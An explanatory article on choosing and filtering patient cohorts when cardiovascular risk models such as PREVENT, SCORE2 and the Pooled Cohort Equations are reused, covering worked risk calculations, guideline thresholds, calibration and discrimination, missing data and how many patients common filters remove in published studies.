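# Choosing and Filtering Patient Cohorts When a Clinical Risk Model Is Reused

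## What is a clinical risk model, and what does reusing one involve?

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that turns a person's measurements into the probability of a future health event, such as a heart attack within the next ten years. Doctors use these models to decide whom to treat before an illness appears. Developers build each model from the records of one group of people, and other researchers then apply it to different people, often in another country or a later decade. These researchers must first choose whose records to use. They usually drop people who already have the disease, people whose measurements fall outside the model's permitted range and people with missing values, often in that order. Cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart and blood vessels) is a good example for studying the effects of these filters, because the developers of its main models have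 published their formulas and eligibility rules, and other teams have tested the models on millions of people.

### From measurements to a probability

A model's predictors are the measurements that go into it. Each has a weight, which the developers estimated from data on people whose later health they knew. The formula multiplies every predictor by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

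PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), the American Heart Association's current set of equations, works this way, and the medical calculator site MDCalc publishes the weights. The equation for a man's ten-year risk of any cardiovascular disease starts from a constant, −3.031. Most predictors enter as distances from a reference value, so a 55-year-old man's predictors add nothing to the constant if he has a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) of 130 mm Hg, total cholesterol of 4.8 mmol/L, HDL or "good" cholesterol of 1.3 mmol/L and an estimated kidney filtration rate (eGFR) of 90, does not have diabetes, does not smoke and takes no relevant medicines. His sum, x, is then −3.031, and his risk, eˣ / (1 + eˣ), is 4.6%.

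Now suppose he smokes. Smoking has a weight of 0.439, which raises x to −2.592 and his risk to 7.0%. Suppose his blood pressure is also 138 instead of 130. The weight for pressure is 0.336 for every 20 mm Hg above 130, so the extra 8 mm Hg add 0.135, which raises x to −2.458 and his risk to 7.9%.

The formula doesn't prevent misuse, since it would return a percentage even for a 25-year-old or a man who had a heart attack last year. Knowing when to use it requires knowing whose data produced the weights. The American Heart Association's online calculator enforces its limits by giving no estimate if any required input is missing or out of range. Body mass index is a required input, but in the formulas that MDCalc prints, it appears only in the equations for heart failure. A man with no recorded weight therefore gets no overall score from the calculator, although the equation for that score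 doesn't use weight.

### Three cardiovascular models

The Pooled Cohort Equations, SCORE2 and PREVENT all predict cardiovascular disease in people who have not yet had it. They differ in whom they cover and in what counts as an event.

*2013 ACC/AHA Cardiovascular Risk Guideline* (Goff, 2013) introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations for American doctors. The work group had enough data only on Black and White Americans and wrote separate equations for each. For everyone else, it suggested using the equations for White people as a stopgap, warning that the results might be too high for Hispanic and Asian Americans. The developers therefore proposed using the model beyond its original population from the start. Race and sex make a large difference to the output. For a 55-year-old non-smoker with the same measurements, Goff gives a ten-year risk of 2.1% for a White woman and 6.1% for a Black man.

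SCORE2 is the European counterpart. In *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, Hageman, Pennells and colleagues fitted one set of weights, then adjusted the predicted risks for four regions of Europe according to each country's cardiovascular death rate. With blood pressure and cholesterol held the same, a 50-year-old male smoker has a predicted risk of 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very high-risk one.

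The 2023 PREVENT equations leave out race and add kidney function and heart failure. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2024) describes deriving the weights from data on about 3.3 million people and checking them on another 3.3 million.

| | Pooled Cohort Equations | SCORE2 | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | US adults aged 40–79 with no atherosclerotic disease (disease from fatty deposits in the arteries) | Europeans aged 40–69 with no cardiovascular disease or diabetes | US adults aged 30–79 with no known cardiovascular disease |
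| Predictors | Age, sex, race, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic pressure and its treatment, diabetes, smoking | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic pressure, smoking | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic pressure, diabetes, smoking, eGFR, blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs; body mass index for heart failure; optionally urine albumin, HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) and neighbourhood deprivation |
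| Event | First non-fatal heart attack, death from coronary heart disease, or any stroke | Non-fatal heart attack or stroke, or cardiovascular death | Atherosclerotic disease and heart failure, together or separately |
| Horizon | 10 years | 10 years | 10 and 30 years |
| Derivation data | Five US cohorts | 45 cohorts in 13 countries, 677,684 people | 25 US data sets, 3,281,919 people |

These differences affect which patients must be filtered out. A researcher who runs SCORE2 on a hospital's records has to exclude everyone with diabetes, while one who runs PREVENT on the same records keeps them. A less obvious difference is in the events the models predict. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* lists death from heart failure among the events that SCORE2 predicts, but not nonfatal heart failure, which PREVENT includes. A 6% risk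 therefore means something different in each model, and the review article *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* cautions against treating the two percentages as interchangeable.

### What a PREVENT score decides

Three American guidelines now rely on PREVENT. The first, on high blood pressure, came out in August 2025. It recommends drug treatment for adults with stage 1 hypertension (130–139 over 80–89 mm Hg) whose ten-year risk is at least 7.5% (Eaton, 2025, *Top Things to Know*). The 55-year-old smoker from the worked example has a risk of 7.9% at a pressure of 138, so he would qualify. At 130 his risk is 7.0%, and unless he has another reason for treatment, his doctor would first recommend three to six months of changes in diet and exercise.

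The guideline on dyslipidemia (unhealthy levels of blood fats) followed in March 2026 and replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, set out its bands for the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic disease. Below 3%, the emphasis is on lifestyle, although some younger adults may still have reason to take a statin. From 3% to just under 5%, a statin is an option to discuss. From 5%, doctors should start one, and from 10%, they should use a high-intensity dose. The 2013 guidelines had set the threshold for statins at 7.5%. The new thresholds had to be lower because PREVENT's estimates are generally 40% to 50% below those of the Pooled Cohort Equations for the same person, according to MDCalc.

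A June 2026 guideline covers cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome, the overlap of heart disease, kidney disease, diabetes and obesity. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), it uses a PREVENT risk of 20% or more as one criterion for stage 3 of the syndrome, and a threshold of 7.5% to help decide which patients get priority for drugs. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (Harris, Bilker and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in adults with type 2 diabetes and stage 2 or 3 of the syndrome, 7.5% is the threshold for starting GLP-1-based drugs or SGLT2 inhibitors, two newer classes of medicine. Harris, Bilker and colleagues are concerned that patients with no score miss the step in the pathway that leads to treatment.

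*Hyperlipidemia* (Carter, 2026), a review for family doctors published in November, still names the older Pooled Cohort Equations alongside PREVENT.

### Four kinds of reuse

Reuse means applying an existing model to people it was not developed on, or for a purpose it was not developed for, with or without changing it. The term covers four different activities, and filtering the cohort causes different problems in each.

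Testing a model's accuracy on new data does not change the model. Researchers compute a score for each person in a dataset, wait to see or look up what happened to them, and compare the outcomes with the scores. A multinational team did this in 2026 for PREVENT and SCORE2 with records from more than 6.4 million people. Filtering the dataset changes the evidence, because the accuracy the researchers report applies to the people they kept.

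Using the model in care also leaves it unchanged, but the score now affects patients. If a filter excludes a patient at this stage, the calculator gives no risk estimate.

Recalibrating or retraining changes the model. Recalibration keeps the relative weights and shifts the overall level of predicted risk to match a new population, while retraining estimates new weights. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* describes SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, a recalibrated version of SCORE2. These changes can also adapt a model to a new purpose. IRBLleida's *An international study validates two of the leading cardiovascular risk prediction tools* mentions scaling factors that adapt PREVENT to predictions one to nine years ahead, which could help in designing drug trials. Filtering the cohort used for recalibration or retraining affects the model itself, because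 the remaining patients' data determine its new values.

Finally, developers build tools and explanations on top of a model. The American Heart Association describes a "heart age" calculator and a set of age- and sex-specific percentiles, both based on the PREVENT equations, and Petal-X is a visual tool for explaining SCORE2 estimates to patients. If developers fit or test such a tool on a filtered dataset, they learn how well it works for the people in that dataset, but not whether it works for the people who were filtered out.

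All four involve up to three groups of people, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The derivation population is the people whose data the developers used to build the model. The target population is the people for whom someone intends to use its output. The analysis sample is whoever remains in a dataset after all the filters. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether PREVENT suits its patients. The derivation population is the 3.3 million Americans whose data the developers used to fit the model's weights. The target population is every patient of the hospital aged 30 to 79 with no known cardiovascular disease. If the hospital's analysts keep only patients with a cholesterol test on file, their analysis sample may be much smaller than the target population, and perhaps healthier or better insured. Harris and colleagues trace PREVENT's difficulties in practice to a mismatch between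 the derivation population, which had complete laboratory predictors by design, and the patients doctors now want to score, who often do not.

### Discrimination and calibration

A risk model's accuracy includes both discrimination, which is how well it ranks people by risk, and calibration, which is how well its predicted percentages match how often events occur. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

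The C statistic measures discrimination. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one person who had an event and one who did not, in which the person with the event had the higher score. If ten people have predicted ten-year risks of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30%, and those at 10% and 30% have heart attacks within the ten years, there are 16 such pairs. The person at 30% has the higher score in all eight of their pairs. The person at 10% has the higher score in six, all except those with the people at 12% and 20%. The C statistic is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Real studies use a version that accounts for people who leave before the ten years are up. In the external validation of PREVENT, the median C statistic was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. For SCORE2, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across the validation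 cohorts.

The calibration ratio is the number of predicted events divided by the number of observed events. The ten predicted risks add up to 100%, or one event, and two occurred, so the ratio is 1 / 2 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the model underestimates risk, and a ratio above 1 means that it overestimates risk. Doubling all ten predictions would bring the ratio to a perfect 1.0, but the C statistic would not change because the ranking would be the same.

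Suppose the researchers remove the person with a predicted risk of 30% because that person's blood pressure is outside the permitted range. The remaining nine people have 0.7 predicted events and one observed event. The calibration ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the C statistic falls from 0.875 to 0.75, even though the model has not changed.

Some papers divide predicted events by observed ones and others do the reverse, so it helps to check which ratio a paper uses. If observed events are divided by predicted ones, 1.25 means the model underestimates risk, and corresponds to a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.80. The PREVENT developers instead used the slope of observed against predicted risk across ten risk groups, and got 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men. A slope above 1 also points to underestimation. Among people with very high levels of protein in the urine, for example, the basic equations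 had a slope of 1.39, and adding the urine measurement brought it down to 1.05. A slope can't be converted exactly into a ratio without the underlying data.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians sort missing data by what caused the gap, because the cause determines whether anything can repair it.

Values are missing completely at random when the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a courier might lose a crate of blood samples, leaving forty people with no cholesterol result. Those forty are on average like everyone else, so dropping them reduces precision somewhat but does not introduce bias.

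Values are, confusingly, called "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on recorded information. Suppose a clinic's doctors order cholesterol tests mostly for older patients and those with high blood pressure. The untested patients tend to be younger and healthier, so dropping them distorts the sample. But the clinic records everyone's age and blood pressure. If tested and untested patients of the same age and blood pressure have similar cholesterol, an analyst can fill the gaps with estimates from the recorded data, which is called imputation.

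Values are missing not at random when their absence depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. For example, a man loses his job, stops going to the doctor and starts living on cheap food that raises his cholesterol. His file shows neither the job loss nor a cholesterol result, so an estimate based on patients with similar records will be too low.

Harris and colleagues argue that laboratory values in American health records are often missing in this last way. They cite a national study of low-income adults in states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In that study, 72.6% of the uninsured received the cholesterol monitoring they needed, compared with 93.7% of the insured. This gap alone does not prove their claim, because if the records show who has insurance, an analyst can account for it and the values may still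 count as missing at random. For their claim to hold, untested people must also differ from tested people with the same insurance, age and medical history. That seems likely, since medical records contain so little about people's lives, but the records cannot confirm it because the check would require the missing values.

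## How do investigators decide which population a risk model should be applied to?

Investigators should decide whom a model is for before they look at who is in the dataset. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, call this the model's intended use, and define it by when someone makes the prediction, for whom and for what purpose. They also distinguish the population, meaning the people (by age, country or illness, for instance), from the setting, meaning the place of use, such as a hospital or a family doctor's clinic. For a model that guides treatment, investigators also need to specify the treatment its patients already take or may soon start, which is the hardest part to write down.

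### Writing the target population down

Suppose an American family clinic wants to use PREVENT. The model's age limits and its bar on prior cardiovascular disease tell the clinic whom it can score but not what the scores are for, and different decisions concern different patients. Together, the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* and Khan and Eaton's summary of the 2026 lipid guideline imply these target populations for two common decisions:

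| | Starting a statin | Starting a blood-pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Aged 30–79, no known atherosclerotic disease (including early disease without symptoms), LDL or "bad" cholesterol of 70–189 mg/dL | Aged 30–79, stage 1 hypertension, no known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease |
| When | The visit at which doctor and patient discuss cholesterol | The visit at which the doctor diagnoses hypertension |
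| Where | This clinic | This clinic |
| Current treatment | No lipid-lowering drug | No blood-pressure drug |
| Decision | Start from a ten-year risk of 5%, discuss from 3% | Start from 7.5%; below that, try lifestyle changes first |
| Equation | Atherosclerotic disease | All cardiovascular disease |

A 60-year-old man with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and a blood pressure of 135 over 85 belongs in the second column but not the first, because the lipid guideline recommends the highest statin dose he can tolerate regardless of his score. A 52-year-old woman with diabetes and the same blood pressure belongs in neither. PREVENT can be used to calculate her risk, but the guideline recommends using the score to judge how intensively to treat her, not whether to treat her.

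Khan and Eaton exclude patients with prior atherosclerotic disease, while the American Heart Association excludes those with any prior cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. A patient with heart failure but no sign of diseased arteries is therefore eligible under Khan and Eaton's definition, despite falling outside the population on which the developers tested the model. The American Heart Association's definition is safer because it excludes such patients.

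Investigators then have to apply the definition to real records. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, did this for statin decisions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where primary-care doctors saw 145,719 adults in 2023. They used the information available at the time of a visit, since a later cholesterol result can't help the doctor decide. They kept people aged 40 to 75 and removed those who already had a reason to take a statin whatever their score (such as diabetes or a very high LDL cholesterol), those for whom a statin was unsafe, those on certain other lipid drugs and those without the necessary measurements. This left 50,123 people, of whom 36,430 were not yet taking a statin.

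The age limits followed earlier practice with the Pooled Cohort Equations. The 2026 guideline starts at 30, so the clinic would have to redefine its target population today, although PREVENT has not changed.

### Should a model be tested only where it will be used?

Sperrin and colleagues think investigators should test a model in the population and setting where someone intends to use it, which they call targeted validation. Accuracy depends on the mix of patients, how common the disease is and how strongly each predictor relates to it, all of which vary from place to place. Their example is T-MACS, a model that helps emergency doctors judge whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. If Hospital A in Manchester plans to use it, the relevant evidence comes from Hospital A's patients. If Hospital B in London also wants to use it, someone has to test it on Hospital B's patients,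 even though the formula is identical. Results from Australia and New Zealand offer little evidence for either hospital.

On this view, calling a model "validated" is meaningless without saying for whom. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that readers may also take the word as approval for clinical use, even though many models that have gone through some form of validation still perform badly.

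Some models do not need to be tested on outside data. If the developers drew their data from the population in which the model will be used, they can measure its accuracy in those data. The sample has to be large, and they have to correct for overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on the data used to build it than on new patients from the same population. For a model of muscle injuries in elite footballers, this correction lowered the C statistic from 0.64 to 0.59.

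*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* sets a stricter standard. It argues that good results in the developers' own data, or in one outside test, are not enough to call a model validated, because patients vary, clinics measure things in different ways, and both change over time. It recommends more validation studies of promising models to learn how much their accuracy varies.

This objection is strongest for heart disease, because a ten-year prediction takes ten years to check. PREVENT's developers used people who entered the datasets between 1992 and 2017 and followed them for 4.8 years on average, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. Even if a clinic matches its validation data closely to its own patients, those data come from patients of a decade ago. Sperrin and colleagues concede that there is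 always a gap in time. They also accept that testing a model across many hospitals helps a hospital that has never tested it, because if accuracy barely varies among the others, it will probably hold there too.

The two sides disagree less than it first seems, since neither defends testing a model on whatever dataset is convenient. Testing in other populations is useful when it shows how much the model's accuracy varies, which an average over a broad group can hide. Kaiser Permanente's *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities* reports that PREVENT predicted risk well overall in Asian, Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander adults, but that its accuracy differed among Asian ethnic subgroups. A clinic whose patients come mostly from one of those subgroups can't rely on the overall result.

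When a clinic has no usable data of its own, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing how the study's population differs from the clinic's, which they call the validation gap, and adjusting for the difference where possible. Suppose a model predicts 50 events per 1,000 non-smokers and 50 occur, but it predicts 80 per 1,000 smokers and 120 occur. In a study where 10% of people smoke, the model predicts 53 events per 1,000 people and 57 occur, a calibration ratio of 0.93. In a clinic where 30% smoke, the same rates give 59 predicted and 71 observed events, and the ratio drops to 0.83. The adjustment assumes that the clinic's smokers have the same risk as the study's smokers, which nobody can confirm without data from the clinic.

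### Narrowing the target, or losing part of it

Investigators narrow the target population on purpose when they exclude people who already have heart disease or whose measurements fall outside the model's range. People excluded because of missing values still belong to the target population but are left out of the analysis.

To tell whether a patient is outside a model's intended population or only missing data, investigators can ask whether a new test would allow the model to score the patient. A 58-year-old with no cholesterol result could have the test, and PREVENT could then score her. A man who had a heart attack last year would be ineligible whatever the test showed, although records miss some earlier heart attacks, so this exclusion works imperfectly. Someone with a body mass index of 43 would still be out of range after being weighed again.

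If investigators exclude everyone with a body mass index of 40 or more and say so, their results can be sound for everyone else, but the study provides no evidence about the scores of the people excluded. If investigators exclude everyone without a cholesterol test, they usually still present the results as true of the whole target population. Those results are wrong to the extent that untested people differ from tested people, and the analysis sample alone can't show how large the error is.

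Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) count deliberate exclusions separately from missing data in *Application of predicting risk of cardiovascular disease events equations*. They started with 3,301 chest-surgery patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. They removed 431 who had repeat operations or other surgery at the same time, and 389 who had suffered severe cardiovascular events before the operation, which left a target population of 2,481. Of these, 1,408 lacked at least one of the values that PREVENT needs, so the final sample was 1,073, or 43% of the target population. At Vanderbilt, the fall from 145,719 to 50,123 reflects both eligibility rules and missing data, so those counts don't give the size of the target population or the share of it lost to missing data.

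Investigators have some choice in how they handle patients whose values fall outside a model's permitted range. Wright and colleagues kept these patients and moved each out-of-range value to the nearest permitted limit, which preserves a wider target population but makes some inputs wrong. The American Heart Association allows this but warns that the resulting score may be too high or too low.

Which values count as missing also depends on the decision. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, PREVENT's heart failure equation uses no cholesterol values. Researchers who wanted only heart failure risk would not need to drop people without a cholesterol test.

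### Treatment is the hard case

Statin use at the start of follow-up looks like an ordinary eligibility question, since a doctor deciding whether to start a statin does not need a score for someone who already takes one. Researchers may still want to include these patients, and PREVENT accepts current statin use as an input. Wright and colleagues instead used published average reductions to estimate what each patient's cholesterol would have been without the drug, and scored everyone as untreated.

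Statins that patients start after the first visit are harder to handle. The doctor and patient want to know the patient's risk without treatment. But if many people in the developers' data began a statin in the third or fourth year, they had fewer heart attacks than they would have had untreated. A model fitted to their records predicts risk under ordinary care, including any treatment started later. Investigators can't solve this with an eligibility rule, because nobody knows at the first visit who will later start a statin.

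Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, tried to measure the effect with pharmacy records from Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics. They included members aged 40 to 75 in 2013 with an LDL cholesterol of 70–189 mg/dL, no atherosclerotic disease, no diabetes and no statin in the previous two years. After further exclusions, 193,885 people remained, and 6,528 had a heart attack, a stroke or a death from coronary heart disease over ten years. Just under half (94,558) filled at least one statin prescription in that time, but only 11% of that group had enough to cover more than 80% of the follow-up.

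In the cohort as a whole, PREVENT did well. People with predicted risks between 5% and 7.5% averaged a prediction of 6.1%, and 5.2% of them had an event. Splitting the cohort by statin use gives a different picture:

| PREVENT risk group | Average prediction | Observed, no statin | Observed, no statin, adjusted for other deaths | Observed, statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 7.5% | 6.1% | about 9.2% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
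| 7.5% to under 10% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| 10% or more | 12% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 9.3% |

(The paper prints 8.2% where the table has 9.2%, but 8.2% lies outside its own confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.9%, and the event counts imply about 9.2%.)

Lee and colleagues conclude that PREVENT underestimates the risk of people who never take a statin and that the Pooled Cohort Equations predict it more accurately. In the untreated group, the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted event rates of 6.1%, 8.6% and 17.0% in the same three bands, and the observed rates were 6.2%, 8.3% and 13.3%. The two models ranked people by risk almost equally well, with C statistics of 0.777 for PREVENT and 0.778 for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

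The study probably exaggerates the gap, partly because it counted anyone who collected a statin before their first event or the end of follow-up as treated. Suppose two patients have the same risk and would both have started a statin in year four. One has a heart attack in year two and is counted as untreated, while the other reaches year four and is counted as treated. Early events are therefore concentrated in the untreated group, because people in the treated group must have had no event before their first prescription. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Counting each person as untreated until their first prescription and as treated afterwards would remove it.

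The groups differed in other ways, since doctors and patients chose who got a statin. Judging by the event counts, about three-quarters of people with a predicted risk of 5% to 7.5% took one at some point, so those who never did were an unusual minority.

Adjusting for deaths from causes other than coronary heart disease weakens the conclusion further. PREVENT's predictions are then within 1.5 percentage points of the observed risk in all three groups. The Pooled Cohort Equations still overestimate risk in every band, predicting 17.0% in the top band against an observed 10.2%.

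Two of the study's eligibility rules also excluded people because their data were incomplete. Requiring an LDL cholesterol between 70 and 189 removed everyone who had no cholesterol test in 2013. Lee and colleagues also required ten full years of membership unless the person died, a condition no doctor could check at the first visit. Someone who died in year two needed only two years of membership to be counted, while a survivor needed ten, which would tend to make fatal events look more common than they were.

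PREVENT probably understates untreated risk, though by an uncertain amount, because its developers did not fully account for statins that people started during follow-up. This matters less in practice than it did when Lee and colleagues published their study. They worried about undertreatment at the old 7.5% threshold, but a patient with a PREVENT score of 6% now qualifies for a statin.

### Reuse at the edge of the intended population

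Researchers often apply a risk model to patients it was not intended for. The new study can differ from the model's intended use in its patients, outcome or time span, and the kind of difference limits what researchers can learn from the study.

Fan and colleagues' chest-surgery study applied PREVENT to a different population, outcome and time span from those it was built for. The patients were Chinese surgical patients, while PREVENT's derivation population was American. The outcome included angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) and rises in troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and PREVENT was not built to predict either. The time span was thirty days instead of ten years. A surgeon can't tell from a ten-year risk of 8% how many complications to expect this month, so the researchers couldn't assess calibration, meaning whether predicted risks matched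 observed rates. They could test only whether patients with higher scores had more complications.

Among the 430 women, PREVENT scores predicted complications modestly, with a C statistic of 0.65 to 0.75 depending on the complication, about as good as existing surgical risk scores. Heart failure was an exception, with higher scores associated with fewer cases. Among the 643 men, scores were not associated with complications after adjustment for other factors. The paper concludes that PREVENT shows preliminary associations in women but not in men.

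That contrast depends on how missing data are handled. When Fan and colleagues filled in the missing values for the 1,408 excluded patients, every score became significantly associated with its matching complications, except the heart failure score in women and the coronary score in men. The apparent difference between the sexes may be due more to which patients had complete records.

People with HIV can meet PREVENT's criteria on paper and still be a poor match for it, because HIV raises cardiovascular risk by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and PREVENT has no input for it. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations*, Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) scored patients with HIV aged 40 to 75 at 23 San Francisco clinics, none with recorded cardiovascular disease. Among the 2,853 patients with complete data, the median ten-year risk was 7.7% with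 the Pooled Cohort Equations and 3.3% with PREVENT. At a threshold of 5%, switching to PREVENT would reduce the share with a strong recommendation for a statin from 67.3% to 28.6%.

The researchers had no records of later heart attacks or strokes, so their study can't show which model is right, and their case against PREVENT is indirect. Earlier studies had found that the Pooled Cohort Equations already predicted too little risk for people with HIV, and PREVENT predicts even less. PREVENT also gave the lowest scores in REPRIEVE, an international trial of statins in 7,757 people with HIV. The median predicted risk was 4.4% with the Pooled Cohort Equations, 3.3% with SCORE2 and 2.2% with PREVENT, according to EATG's *Which CVD risk calculator is best in HIV care?*. The review *Beyond Lipid Lowering* says that PREVENT tended to underestimate the participants' risk.

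How an underestimated risk affects care depends on the decision the score informs. Khan and Eaton note that lipid-lowering drugs benefit people with HIV from the age of 40 even when their predicted risk is low, and the guideline uses PREVENT to help identify people who may need more intensive treatment. A score that is too low could therefore lead to too weak a dose, but it shouldn't by itself rule out a statin.

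A mismatch in outcome or time span between a model and a new cohort is easier to correct than a mismatch in patients. *A multicentre evaluation of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* tested seven older scores over five years in 2,582 patients at seven English HIV clinics. The researchers matched the events they counted to those each score predicts and rescaled the predictions to five years. QRISK3, a British model, had the best calibration, but the comparison is rough because only 94 patients had an event.

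Rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints, is another case where only the population is mismatched, and here researchers had the outcomes. Johnson, Frideres and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, used the records of American veterans. They counted the same events that PREVENT predicts and followed people for up to ten years, reducing the expected number of events for anyone with shorter follow-up. The 30,687 patients with arthritis had 1.83 times as many events as predicted, a calibration ratio of 0.55.

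The study also included 231,752 veterans without arthritis, matched by age, sex and year of enrolment, and they had 1.44 times as many events as predicted (a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.69). Much of the shortfall therefore comes from something about veterans, or about how the researchers identified events, and PREVENT would underpredict events in this health system with or without arthritis. Dividing the figure for veterans with arthritis, 1.83, by 1.44 suggests that arthritis accounts for about 27% more events on top of the general shortfall. Without the comparison group, the underprediction due to arthritis would have looked about three times as large.

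Johnson and colleagues suggest preferring the version of PREVENT that includes HbA1c, because it lowered the ratio of observed to predicted events in arthritis patients from 1.83 to 1.21. It also lowered the ratio in the comparison group, from 1.44 to 0.88, so it predicted too many events there. Adding HbA1c raised predictions in both groups but widened the gap between them. The ratio in arthritis patients was 27% higher than in the comparison group without HbA1c, and 38% higher with it.

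## How many people do the usual filters remove?

In three cohorts from published studies that reused PREVENT or SCORE2, the filters for missing and out-of-range values removed 52%, 34% and 16% of people with no recorded disease.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested PREVENT on primary-care patients of Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) used the 1999–2010 rounds of NHANES, a national US health survey, to look for groups of people in whom PREVENT ranks risk poorly. *Petal-X* (Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues, 2024) took the patient data for its visual explanation of SCORE2 from a teaching version of the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since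 1948.

In the table, each percentage is a share of the people who had reached that step.

| Step | Sutter Health | NHANES | Framingham teaching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the dataset | More than 1.4 million | 62,160 | 4,434 |
| Aged 30–79 (Framingham: attended the third examination) | 767,177 | 23,920 | 3,263 |
| Removed: pregnant | No such filter | 466 (1.9%) | No such filter |
| Removed: prior disease | 12,593 (1.6%) | 2,272 (9.7%) | 596 (18.3%), including diabetes |
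| Left with no recorded disease | 754,584 | 21,182 | 2,667 |
| Removed: missing values | 339,715 (45.0%) | 3,151 (14.9%) | 905 (33.9%), together with out-of-range values |
| Removed: out-of-range values | 53,091 (12.8%) | 259 (1.4%) | Counted in the row above |
| Left at the end | 361,778 | 17,772 | 1,762 |
| Share of those with no recorded disease | 47.9% | 83.9% | 66.1% |

Ren and colleagues then lost another 24 people whose records they could not link to death data, which left 17,748.

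The share of patients kept depends on the starting group. Sutter's final sample is 48% of the patients with no recorded disease, but about 24% of everyone in the dataset, because 717,405 patients were under 30 or over 79. The 48% is more informative because PREVENT isn't meant for people outside that age range.

### The Sutter study

The study included patients with at least two primary-care visits between January 2010 and September 2023. Yan and colleagues used the two years after each patient's first visit as a baseline period. They counted a cardiovascular diagnosis in that period as prior disease, took every predictor from the same period, and began follow-up when it ended. A man who first visited in 2012 and had his first cholesterol test in 2015 would therefore count as having no cholesterol value.

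A longer baseline period would leave fewer values missing, but the measurements would be older. *Robust Causal Inference for EHR-based Studies of Point Exposures with Missingness* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a study of surgical patients with type 2 diabetes. Looking back a short time before surgery left up to 67% of patients without the data needed to judge eligibility, while looking back further risked including people who no longer had diabetes.

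Many of the 339,715 Sutter patients removed probably had no blood test in the two years. Of those removed, 99,757 lacked one predictor, 49,851 lacked two and 190,107 lacked three or more. (The paper prints "more than 3" for the last group, but the counts add up to the total only if it means three or more.) Total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and creatinine, which is used to calculate eGFR, all come from blood tests, so a patient who had no blood test would lack all three and fall into the last group.

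Patients also needed at least one primary-care visit after follow-up began. The study gives no separate count of patients removed by this rule. The rule could exclude some events, because a patient who died of a heart attack before returning to the clinic would not qualify.

The 361,778 people who remained had a mean age of 53, and a third of them were Asian or Hispanic. Over an average of 8.1 years, 22,648 (6.3%) had a cardiovascular event. These are the results for total cardiovascular disease:

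| Group | Patients | Had an event | C statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 81,424 | 3.2% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Black | 12,134 | 9.0% | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 5.5% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| White | 193,337 | 7.9% | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Other | 11,600 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 22,386 | 2.7% | 0.84 | 0.71 |

A slope above 1 suggests that the model underestimates risk. Yan and colleagues conclude that PREVENT had good discrimination and calibration across these groups, with some overestimation in Asian patients. They also compared it with the Pooled Cohort Equations in the 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. The two models ranked patients about equally well, but the Pooled Cohort Equations substantially overestimated the risk of atherosclerotic disease in every group.

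The slope can make calibration look better than it is. Asian Indian patients had a slope of 0.99, which the paper describes as the best calibration of any Asian subgroup, but in every Asian subgroup the predicted risk was at least 1.23 times the observed risk. The slope misses this because it only measures whether observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. If a model predicts risks of 2, 4 and 6% for three equal-sized groups whose true rates are 1, 3 and 5%, the slope is 1.0, although the model predicts a third more events than occur.

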